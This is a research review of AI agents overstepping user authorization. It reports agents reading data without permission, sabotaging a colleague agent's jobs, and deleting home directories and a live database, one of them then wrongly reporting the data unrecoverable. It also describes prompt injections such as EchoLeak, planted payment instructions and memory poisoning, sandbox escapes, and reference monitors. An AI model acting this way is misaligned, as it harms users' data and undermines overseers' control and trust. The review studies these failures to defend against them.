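Sonnet 4.6 finished the task in 92.3% of runs, drifted in 57.1%, and finished without drifting in 39.9%. Subtraction gives the other figures in this table.

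| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Finished the task | Did not finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed within its limits | 39.9% | 3.0% | 42.9% |
| Drifted | 52.4% | 4.7% | 57.1% |
| Total | 92.3% | 7.7% | 100% |

A company that checked only whether the work was done would see a 92% success rate and miss the oversteps in more than half of the successful runs. Overstepping did not help Sonnet finish, since it completed about 92% of the runs with an overstep and 93% of those without one.

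Sonnet drifted most often by reading data it wasn't authorized to read, which happened in 45% of runs. Drift in tools, scope and time each occurred in 13% to 15% of runs. Agents tended to collect extra data early in a run and expand the task later. The 57% therefore includes many cases that are less serious than sending an unapproved email, although looking through a manager's mailbox is not trivial.

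Agents could usually have avoided drifting. Cao and colleagues ran eight models up to four times each on the tasks. For 86% of the 644 tasks they analysed, at least one run finished without drifting. Of the remaining 89 tasks, no run finished 54, and only runs that drifted finished the other 35.

In a less reassuring check, one person audited 20 randomly chosen tasks and found a feasible compliant path in 14 (70%). The auditor's test was stricter than checking whether some model had managed the task, because every step had to be necessary and every detail had to come from the request or an earlier tool result. With so few tasks, the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Still, some of the recorded drift may come from badly designed tasks. Fixed rules detected the drift, but a language model judged whether the agent had finished the task, and the auditor found valid success criteria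 in only 14 of the 20 tasks.

### When low drift means low competence

An agent that does nothing never exceeds its authority. Llama-4-Maverick had the lowest drift rate in the benchmark, 2.9%, but it finished only 26.9% of its tasks. To distinguish restraint from inability, Cao and colleagues calculate how often a model finishes when it does not drift:

clean successes ÷ (1 − drift rate)

Maverick finished the task in about 26% of the runs where it didn't drift (0.251 ÷ 0.971), compared with about 93% for Sonnet. Sonnet drifted roughly twenty times as often as Maverick but still finished more runs without drifting. Ministral-3-14B, a mid-sized model, had the highest rate of finishing without drifting, at 62.7% of runs.

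Across the 13 models, those that completed more tasks also tended to drift more, with a correlation of 0.86. This doesn't establish that capability causes drift, since the models come from only five families and differ in training as well as ability. Size is a poor predictor of drift, as the largest Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, drifted less than the one with 35 billion. When individual runs were compared, controlling for model family and task type, successful runs were not measurably more likely to include drift. One plausible explanation for the correlation is that a competent agent gets further into a task and so has more chances to exceed its authority.

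Some apparent remedies have the same problem. With a planner-executor design, in which the agent first writes a plan and then carries it out, Qwen3.6-35B drifted in 8% of runs, down from 61%. But the share of its non-drifting runs that finished the task also fell, from 94% to 23%.

### How much depends on the tasks

AuthorizationBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in October, gives a much lower rate. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding a user's instructions into 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's sensitive code there. Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3.

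The number of opportunities could explain much of the difference between 19% and Sonnet's 57%. The Authorization Drift Benchmark has about six marked points per task at which an agent might overstep, and one overstep is enough for the run to count. If an agent had a 13% chance of overstepping at each of six points, and these chances were independent, it would drift in

1 − 0.87⁶ ≈ 57%

of runs. A rate per run therefore means little without knowing how many chances the agent had.

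In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led to more oversteps than malicious injections did (23.5% against 17.6%), possibly in part because developers have trained models against injection for years. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have helped, since the simulated user refused any proposal outside the authorization, but agents that ask may also be more careful in general.

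Agents stop to ask the user less often than their answers to hypothetical questions suggest. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short scenarios, first showing them a proposed action and asking what they would do, then giving them the same task with working tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when it had to act, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A developer who only questions a model about permissions will therefore overestimate how often it checks with the user.

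DelegationBench also shows that the limits of an agent's authority can be unclear. Three people labelled its 156 scenarios and agreed unanimously on only 79. In 12 scenarios, the user had not requested the action at all, but in eight of those a majority of the labellers still thought the agent should go ahead. Many users would presumably see some of what a benchmark counts as drift as reasonable initiative. Models did far better when the rules were written down. The three models that Pochampally tested on explicit rules reached at least 97% balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on each kind of case.

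### One agent, a network or a hierarchy

MASDRIFT, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, has 600 office tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support, each with explicit limits on what the agent may do. A user might ask the agent to check and prepare a batch of vendor payments, but reserve the right to approve them before anything is paid. On average, the agent has about 11 tools, and the user reserves about three of the available actions, almost all of which are irreversible.

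Xu and colleagues ran every task with a single agent and with eight kinds of team. In a peer network, any agent can hand work to any other. In a supervisor tree, supervisors divide the work and only the workers at the bottom carry it out, although supervisors may use tools when combining the results. The table gives averages over five models for teams whose agents had no special roles. "Completed" means the agents carried out every required step.

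| Structure | Agents | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Peer network | 2 | 0.8% | 87.0% |
| Peer network | 4 | 0.8% | 86.3% |
| Peer network | 8 | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| Tree, one supervisor level | 3 | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Tree, two supervisor levels | 7 | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Tree, three supervisor levels | 15 | 19.8% | 98.6% |

The rate for a single agent never exceeded 1% with any of the five models. This is much lower than the rates in the Authorization Drift Benchmark, probably because these users said what they were withholding, while the requests audited in that benchmark contained no explicit prohibition. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Pochampally's result on explicit rules.

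Adding levels of supervision raised the rate of unauthorized actions, while adding peers did not. The third level was a particularly poor tradeoff, since it raised completion by less than half a point and unauthorized actions by eight points. But with DeepSeek V4 Flash, sensitive content reached someone outside its permitted audience more often in peer networks (14% to 18% of tasks) than in supervision trees (8% to 11%). A language model judged whether this had happened, whereas fixed rules detected the unauthorized actions.

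Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to restatement. An agent in a peer network can act directly on the user's request, but a worker in a tree knows only what its supervisors passed on. They found that most lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, even in the deepest trees. Deeper trees therefore have more agents with tools below the point where the limit was lost. Limits were lost even though the supervisors' instructions required every handoff to include a heading for the user's authorization boundary.

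This explanation fits some of the data badly. In three-level trees, Qwen3.7 Plus took unauthorized actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judging model found a weakened or missing limit in only 1.3%. Either the judge missed many weakened or lost limits, or most of these agents acted even though they had received the limit. The paper's counts also conflict. Its rates for Qwen imply about 55 runs with a lost limit across all the teams, but its breakdown by handoff lists 733.

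Some of the effect may come from heavier tool use in the trees. Workers in a tree had instructions to complete their assignment end to end with all relevant tools, and supervisors had instructions to use any remaining relevant tool before finishing. Peers had no such instructions. With DeepSeek, going from one level to three multiplied tool calls by 4.7 and unauthorized calls by 6.4, so much of the increase in unauthorized calls came from making more calls overall. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that depth, handoffs and tool use rise together in their design and that they cannot separate the effects.

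### A strong lead with cheaper workers

Running a leading model for every agent is expensive, so developers may have one direct cheaper models. Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead and the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano in every other position. The results for the four kinds of tree, including one with specialized roles, were as follows.

| Team | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Tasks in which a limit was weakened or lost |
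|---|---|---|
| All Sol | 1.0% | 46.5% |
| All Nano | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Sol leading Nano | 24.9% | 50.9% |

The mixed team did worse than either model on its own. When Sol led, the user's limit was often lost in the handoffs, usually at the first one. Sol workers still rarely did anything unauthorized, perhaps because they judged for themselves that a payment or a medical record needed approval. Nano workers acted on the instructions they received. When Nano led, the limit was nearly always passed on, but Nano workers still took unauthorized actions more often than Sol workers.

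A company that tested Sol alone would have seen almost no unauthorized actions and could easily have concluded it was safe to put in charge. Xu and colleagues see a parallel in the July 2026 incident in which a Codex sub-agent deleted most of a user's home directory, although the sub-agent was running Sol.

The all-Sol results are less certain than the others because, judging by the paper's token totals, this team ran only about 200 of the 600 tasks in each structure. The smaller sample hardly affects a gap as wide as 1.0% against 24.9%. However, the study includes only one mixed pair, and another pair might behave differently.

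### Two ways to preserve the user's limits

Xu and colleagues also tested two fixes. In both, a separate agent first reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes one rule for each tool, stating which calls are permitted and whether they need approval. A reference monitor, which is software outside the working agents, then checks each call before it runs.

The monitor assigns two numbers from 0 to 2. The first, ρ, is 0 if the call falls within the permitted range, 1 if this is unclear and 2 if it does not. The second, ζ, is 0 if the request already authorizes the action, 1 if the action needs later approval and 2 if it is never allowed. The stricter number decides:

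verdict = max(ρ, ζ)

A verdict of 0 lets the call run, 1 requires the user's confirmation and 2 blocks it. If the purchasing agent tries to reply to one of this week's suppliers, the call is within range but needs approval, so the verdict is max(0, 1) = 1 and the manager must confirm it. If the agent tries to send a contract to a stranger, the call is out of range, so the verdict is max(2, 1) = 2 and the monitor blocks it.

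The two repairs differ in which rules the monitor applies. One always applies the rules written from the original request, which no handoff can change. The other passes the rules down the chain, and each handoff can narrow but not widen them. The table shows the range across the six model configurations, including the mixed team.

| Measure | Check against the original request | Pass narrowing rules down the chain |
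|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an unauthorized action | 0.4% to 5.2% | 0% to 0.2% |
| Change in completion | +1.1 to −4.5 points | −5.0 to −36.3 points |
| Required calls blocked | 0.4% to 3.5% | 7.1% to 54.5% |
| Extra tokens | 6.6% to 19.3% | 16.2% to 42.0% |

Checking against the original request cut the mixed team's unauthorized actions from 12.5% to 2.0% of tasks across all eight team structures and lowered completion by 4.5 points. The chain of narrowing rules cut unauthorized actions to zero, but it blocked about half of the required calls and lowered completion by 36.3 points.

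The chain blocked so much because the model that narrowed the rules at each step had to guess what later agents would need. It was given the inherited rules, the subtask and the next agent's role, but not the user's original request. Suppose a coordinator assigns a worker to answer a supplier's question about delivery, and the new rules restrict the file tool to delivery schedules. The worker then finds that the answer depends on an item in the price list. The manager would have let it look, but the restriction is permanent, so the worker cannot open the file.

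These losses can compound. If each handoff left a necessary tool usable 80% of the time, only about 51% of such tools would remain usable after three handoffs. The rule that authority may only narrow was working as designed, but it does not prevent authority from narrowing too far.

A monitor that checks actions against the original request avoids this because it does not depend on what anyone wrote in a handoff. The remaining unauthorized actions look worse than they are, because the tests had no live user and the software automatically approved every request for confirmation. When the researchers recalculated the results as if the user had refused every request, unauthorized actions fell to 0.1% or less in every configuration. Completion fell by up to another 1.1 points in five configurations and by 5.8 in the sixth. It might fall less with real users, because the recalculation did not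 let agents replan after a refusal. A hurried user who approves everything would still get the original, higher rates of unauthorized actions.

Both repairs also depend on the user stating the limits, so the results do not show how well the rule-writing agent would handle a request that leaves them to common sense.

### When the software lists a colleague's work as an option

In Kanchi's study from November, two agents running the same model each had to prepare a software release before a deadline, and they shared a limited pool of machines. Either could cancel or restart the other's jobs, which lay outside its assignment. Kanchi varied the reward, using the formula

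R = (1 − λ)S + λ(50 + (S − S′)/2)

where S is the agent's score and S′ its colleague's. When λ is 0, only the agent's own result counts. When λ is 1, only the difference between them does. An agent stuck at 0 while its colleague is heading for 100 would then receive nothing, but it could raise its reward to 50 by ruining the colleague's release.

Kanchi also varied whether the agent's list of possible actions included ones that affected the colleague, and whether the list stated their effect. When the list omitted these actions, no agent took them in any of 12 combinations of model and conditions, even though the tool was still available. The table shows in how many of 52 runs an agent interfered when the list included them.

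| Reward based on | Effect stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Comparison with colleague | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Comparison with colleague | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Permissions were the same throughout, so the difference came from how the software presented the actions. Leaving an action off the list does not always prevent it, however. In an earlier, smaller test in the security-incident queue, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten runs even though the action was not listed. The incentive to interfere was also unusually strong, because the setup rewarded agents for a colleague's failure, which few offices do deliberately. The agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of 1,247 runs, although Kanchi's simulations showed that it could have with perfect play.

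Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 runs. In the matching incident-queue test, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 interfered in nine runs out of ten. When the newer models explained a refusal, they usually mentioned harm or fairness, and much less often the limits of their assignment. They might therefore be less reliable when exceeding their authority looks harmless, such as when reading a colleague's files. Opus 5.5 may also have recognized that it was being tested.

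Kanchi then tried two safeguards in a redesigned incident queue where both agents had enough time to succeed. One was a fixed rule that blocked any action on a resource assigned to someone else, and the other was a smaller model that approved or rejected each call. Without them, Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek in 24, and colleagues missed deadlines in 15 and 14 runs respectively. With either safeguard, interference fell to zero and missed deadlines to at most one. The fixed rule guarantees zero interference because it blocks exactly the actions the study counts as interference. It needs no extra model calls, while the smaller model added 10 to 30 per run, with a median delay of 0.82 seconds each.

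The one remaining missed deadline came from an agent that exaggerated the severity of its own incident, which neither safeguard could detect. Kanchi proposes addressing this kind of harm by adapting designs that evaluate an action's purpose or effect, such as DelegateGuard.

### When the user changes the instructions

A manager might tell an agent to include a discount and later withdraw that instruction. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang and colleagues measured how well agents cope with such changes. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, uses tasks with checkable answers and compares how agents perform when a simulated user states the final request at once and when the user reaches it through a series of changes.

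All eight models did much worse with the changing conversation. On 125 tasks, they gave fully correct answers 58–64% of the time when they received the final request directly. In the hardest conversations, that fell to 18–26%. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, dropped from 59.2% to 18.4%.

The average score was 0.469 when instructions changed during the conversation, compared with 0.734 over the same number of turns without changes and 0.778 for a single clear request. Length alone therefore did not cause the drop. Not all failures came from agents obeying withdrawn instructions. Agents often left out a deleted requirement correctly but then made another mistake, such as putting a new value in the wrong field.

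The researchers' fix, StateForge, keeps a list of the user's current requirements. After each message, a model removes anything the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with conclusions that depended on it, and gives the agent the updated list. In a test on medium-difficulty conversations, this raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467, recovering about a quarter of the drop from 0.778. A perfect list raised it only to 0.549, so the old conversation still interfered even when the agent knew exactly what the user wanted.

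A simpler method may work as well as StateForge. Zhang and colleagues could not show that StateForge was better than a plain recap that used the same number of model calls and tokens. In a separate test with live tools, the measured loss disappeared when the user restated the complete request at the end.

IntentFlux scores the quality of the work, not unauthorized actions, so it gives only indirect evidence about withdrawn permissions. An agent that loses track of a changed discount could plausibly lose track of a changed permission too, but nobody has shown that the two failures happen at the same rate.

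### When every agent keeps to its own part

Teams can also fail because their members keep too strictly to their assignments. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) that agents in a team may ignore a danger that the same model would have dealt with when working alone.

In one of their tasks, a project manager and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

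(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents could not meet both goals, and teams chose to save money more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But when the task was to build a news recommender that limited misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another.

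The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which means people in a group leaving a problem to someone else. Each coding agent had one module to write. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice missed cases and try to fix them. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence is weaker for the news recommender, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from the transcripts, so its mistakes could affect the analysis.

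A group chat helped only some models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most dependable fix combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program. In the sepsis task, it raised the team's score by 32 points on average.

MASDRIFT suggests that appointing a checker is not enough. One of its two-level trees included a worker assigned to check compliance, and agents in that tree took unauthorized actions in 12.6% of tasks, slightly more than the 11.7% in the tree without special roles. The compliance worker was one of four workers and saw only what its supervisor passed down. By contrast, the safety lead in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues was responsible for the entire result and could change any agent's file.

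Giving a lead agent that much power creates another risk, because an agent that can edit everything can also exceed its authority in any part of the work. The purchasing manager would need an agent with narrower powers, one that sees her original request and every outgoing email and can block emails but not send them.

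## What has happened in deployed products?

In the best-documented cases from deployed products, researchers found most of the injection flaws before any known attacker used them. Users' known losses came mainly from agents that nobody had attacked. This may partly reflect which harms get noticed, since a user will soon notice a deleted home directory, but a company may never learn that a confidential document was leaked.

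### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about users' work by searching their email and documents and adding relevant passages to the context window. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could exploit this by sending a single email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could extract any data in Copilot's context without relying on specific behaviour by the user, who might only have asked an ordinary work question. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and called it the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability.

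Copilot works with the user's own access to Microsoft 365 and is designed to follow strict permission rules. The problem arose when a stranger's email and the user's confidential material entered the same context window. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the researchers object that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. This is another confused deputy problem, because Copilot could open documents that the sender could not.

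Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Willison calls the combination behind it the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. The purchasing manager's agent has all three if it can send mail without her approval.

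Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings on June 11. Customers did not have to do anything. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw. Outsiders would find this hard to check, since victims of a zero-click attack have little to report.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw with a critical score of 9.3 and classifies it as ordinary command injection. A count of flaws filed under MITRE's entry for language model prompts would therefore probably miss it.

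### Web pages that ask agents to pay

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns in which attackers, rather than researchers, wrote the injected text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers first raised their websites' search rankings, then placed instructions for AI agents in parts of the pages that people do not see.

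One website posed as the documentation for a piece of programming software. Its text instructed agents working on coding tasks to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker also used the site to try to cheat human developers. The other website impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its text instructed agents to treat the site as the authoritative source.

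Zscaler ran its own agent against both sites with 26 different models. Four models made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the false DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference to the real one. With the real site for comparison, no model was fooled. An agent that starts from a search engine may lack such a reference, which is presumably why the attackers tried to raise their sites' search rankings.

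These were real attacks, but the payments took place in Zscaler's sandbox, and Mascellino reports no victims. Four of the 26 models paid, but this doesn't mean that 15% of agents would, because some models have far more users than others and many coding agents can't make payments.

Buying the false key looks like part of fixing the error, although the user has not authorized any spending. Software companies cannot patch the false pages, because the pages are not part of their products, but they can require the user's approval before an agent pays anyone.

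### Four disclosures in July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, wrote that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July, and that all four attacks exploited the same underlying flaw. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security vendor's digest of that month's research, makes the stronger claim that attackers always got in through content the agent read, but several of the flaws it lists do not fit that description. The table compares four disclosures from that month.

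| Product | How the attack starts | What it exposes | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension | Another browser extension imitates a click by the user | Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar | A missing check in ordinary code |
| ChatGPT Workspace and Agent Builder | The user follows a phishing link | The user's connected services, through a new agent with approvals turned off | A forged web request, a long-established type of bug |
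| Kiro, Amazon's coding environment | The agent reads hidden text on a web page | The developer's privileges | Prompt injection, made worse by an agent that could edit its own configuration |
| Personal agents with memory and access to email | The agent reads one email | The agent's memory and later answers | Prompt injection |

Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. The security firm Manifold found that the software did not check whether a person had made the click, so a malicious extension could start a task that read the user's mail. Manifold considered the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reports that the vulnerable code stayed unchanged through eight updates. Manifold told Anthropic about the flaw on May 21, according to Adversa AI, and could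 still reproduce it in the version released on July 7.

No text misled the model here. Engineers can fix the flaw like any other missing check, and an attacker must first get a malicious extension into the victim's browser. But the agent makes the consequences worse. IANS's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) points out that browser agents work inside sessions where the user has already logged in, often to several services at once.

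The Kiro attack began as a true injection. Hidden text on a web page led the agent to rewrite the file that listed its tools, and Kiro then automatically started a tool that the attacker controlled. An agent that can edit this file can give itself any tool that the file allows, so limiting its initial tools provides little protection. Amazon fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-10591).

CybersecAsia's *Just a single malicious email can poison your AI agent’s memory* (2026) describes the memory attack, in which a single email could make an agent store a false fact about its user, conceal the change, and rely on that fact later. Gadgil and colleagues had found it difficult to make two coding agents overwrite their memory files. Personal assistants may be easier targets because they are designed partly to record facts from a user's mail.

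All four disclosures were demonstrations by researchers, but in February 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported numerous real attempts by ordinary businesses to make AI assistants remember and recommend them. The businesses published links that opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in, including an instruction about what to remember. An assistant cannot easily reject this text as someone else's, because it arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft found that the attempts varied in effectiveness. The likely result is biased advice rather than theft, but a user who asks the assistant to choose a supplier could still lose money.

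### The Codex deletions

OpenAI had warned of overstepping before it released the model involved in the best-documented deletions. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on June 26, reports that in coding tasks the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions the user had not asked for, but that the absolute rates remained low.

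The card also describes a test of whether a model can finish a task without overwriting a user's changes and data. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on preserving them and equalled it on a measure that also required finishing the task. OpenAI had added prompts urging extra caution to earlier models, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead so that the models could work more autonomously. Nobody has shown whether the old prompts would have prevented what followed.

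OpenAI made the models generally available on July 9. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes a new "ultra" mode in which Sol can delegate work to other models. On July 10, Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company, was using this mode in Codex for a cleanup task. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) records that a sub-agent assigned to review got a file path wrong and began deleting Shumer's home directory. By the time Shumer stopped it, it had deleted most of the files.

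*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collected other reports from the same week. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after Sol ran what it called "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Another developer reported that Sol had deleted files it should not have touched. In every reported case, the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox, which would have limited what the agent's commands could reach.

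On July 16, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as saying the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 deleting users' files. The deletions most commonly occurred when users had turned on full access without a sandbox or automatic review, a feature that checks risky actions before they run. The model tried to set up a temporary folder, then deleted the user's home directory by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen even in the unprotected mode.

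OpenAI promised more safeguards. Techzine reported that the company was also changing the standing instructions Codex gives the model and steering more users toward safer permission settings. In August, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported that OpenAI had patched the bug, which had made a cleanup routine meant for temporary folders run on real files.

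Sottiaux's explanation fits Shumer's loss much better than it fits Lemos's. Shumer's sub-agent apparently meant to delete something temporary but targeted the wrong location, while Lemos's agent took a step nobody had requested. Both count as drift under Cao and colleagues' definition, but they call for different remedies. Training an agent to ask before it expands a task might have saved Lemos's database, but it would have done little for Shumer, because an agent that believes it is emptying a temporary folder sees no reason to ask.

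The public record shows that a sub-agent assigned to review was able to delete files. A reviewer that could only read and search, like the one in Anthropic's documentation, could not have done this damage, even if it misread a path. The record does not establish that any limit was lost in a handoff here, although Xu and colleagues see a parallel with their own experiments.

A sandbox would probably have prevented Shumer's loss too, and the lack of reported deletions by sandboxed agents supports Vaughan's argument for using one. This evidence is limited because people who give an agent full access may also give it riskier work. Sandboxes can also fail. Adversa AI's digest lists research on seven escapes from the sandboxes of coding tools, including Codex. The agents rarely broke through the sandbox directly and more often wrote files that a trusted program outside it later ran.

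The problem may be older than GPT-5.6. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a student using an earlier model reports asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in one project directory. The student says Codex began deleting files across the whole drive, destroying about 700 gigabytes of data. OpenAI confirmed the July deletions, but nobody appears to have confirmed this account.

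That confirmation is stronger evidence than the number of places that recorded the story. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an intergovernmental monitor of AI incidents, and the AI Incident Database both draw on press coverage, which began with a few users' own posts.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

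Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized publicly. The company said it would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

Lemkin gave an explicit instruction directly to the agent that broke it, so neither an unstated limit nor a careless handoff explains the deletion. Single agents rarely ignored explicit limits in the tests by Xu and colleagues, but a popular coding product runs so many tasks that even a very low failure rate would produce some disasters. Separating the databases is a stronger remedy than a firmer instruction because it does not depend on the agent obeying.

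### How common are injection attempts?

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) gives the most carefully described count of injections on the web. The researchers searched several versions of Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. They looked for common injection phrases, used a Gemini model to judge whether each passage seemed out of place, and checked the results by hand.

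Most of the initial matches were harmless discussions of prompt injection, such as research papers and security articles. Many of the genuine injections were pranks that tried to change an assistant's tone, attempts by businesses to get recommended, or requests that AI agents stay away. One website tried to waste agents' time with a page that never finished loading. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files. Google found these crude and thought many came from individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks.

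The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the page counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. One change over three months is a poor basis for a forecast, but if growth continued at the same rate, the number of pages would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.04).

The scan also missed most social media and pages that require a login, because Common Crawl leaves them out. No web archive includes private email, which is how an attacker would reach the purchasing manager. The scan searched for familiar phrases, which competent attackers avoid, so it may have missed the most dangerous injections.

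The security company Forcepoint also studied injections on the web. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organized tools. The payment scams that Zscaler described a few months later also suggest organization, since the scammers combined planted text with search manipulation and had a clear way to profit.

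Check Point, another security company, reports much faster growth. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites the company's finding that detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts it observed. Google counted each web page once, while Check Point counted prompts, so one planted page that a thousand agents read could produce a thousand detections. Detections can also rise because a company improves its detector or gains customers whose agents read more outside text.

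When real attacks are rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the prompts a detector flags. Suppose a detector flags 1% of all prompts, including 0.5% of the harmless ones. About half of the flagged prompts would then be harmless. Without the detector's false-alarm rate, nobody can tell how many of the prompts that Check Point flagged were attacks.

Neither company's count measures harm. If agents read planted text n times, a model obeys with probability p, and an obedient agent has the tools it needs with probability q, the expected number of harmful actions is

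n × p × q

Here q is the probability among agents that obey. Google's count of pages does not measure n, because some pages have many readers and others have none. Check Point's figure is closer to n, but only for the systems Check Point monitors. Laboratory tests estimate p, though usually with stronger attacks than Google found on the web. Public data on q are scarce, although a company deploying an agent can reduce q more easily than the other factors.

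Delegation drift has no comparable count, because there is no planted text to search for. OpenAI mentioned a "handful" of reports, but the number of Codex sessions has not been published, so the rate is unknown. The incidents that become public are also unrepresentative. Most are deletions, whereas unauthorized reading was common in laboratory tests. Users will probably never report an agent that looks through the wrong mailbox but still writes a good email.

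## What does the OWASP Top 10 say about them?

OWASP has ranked prompt injection first in all three editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. Neither that list nor OWASP's separate list for agents has an entry for delegation drift. The closest match is Excessive Agency, which covers the unnecessary access and autonomy that let a malfunctioning model do damage. It rose from sixth place to third in the current edition, dated August 3, 2026.

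OWASP is a foundation, not a regulator, so its lists have no legal force. But auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from Respan, which sells security testing for agents. A business that sells an office agent may well have to explain how it handles each entry, and buyers are less likely to ask about a risk that has no entry.

### How OWASP ranked the risks

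OWASP (2024) dates the first edition to August 1, 2023, and the second, called the 2025 edition, to November 18, 2024. Both rankings were based only on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project's leaders also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. They built classifiers to sort the incidents by type, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort.

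The vote still counts for about three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project leaders favour the vote because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The incident data can still move an entry up or down a tier when it differs sharply from the vote. Misinformation, for example, came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident count, and it finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

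Prompt injection won the vote, but by incident count alone it would not have made the top ten. A simple average of ranks could not have kept it in first place. Even if it came eleventh by incident count, its weighted rank would have been

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

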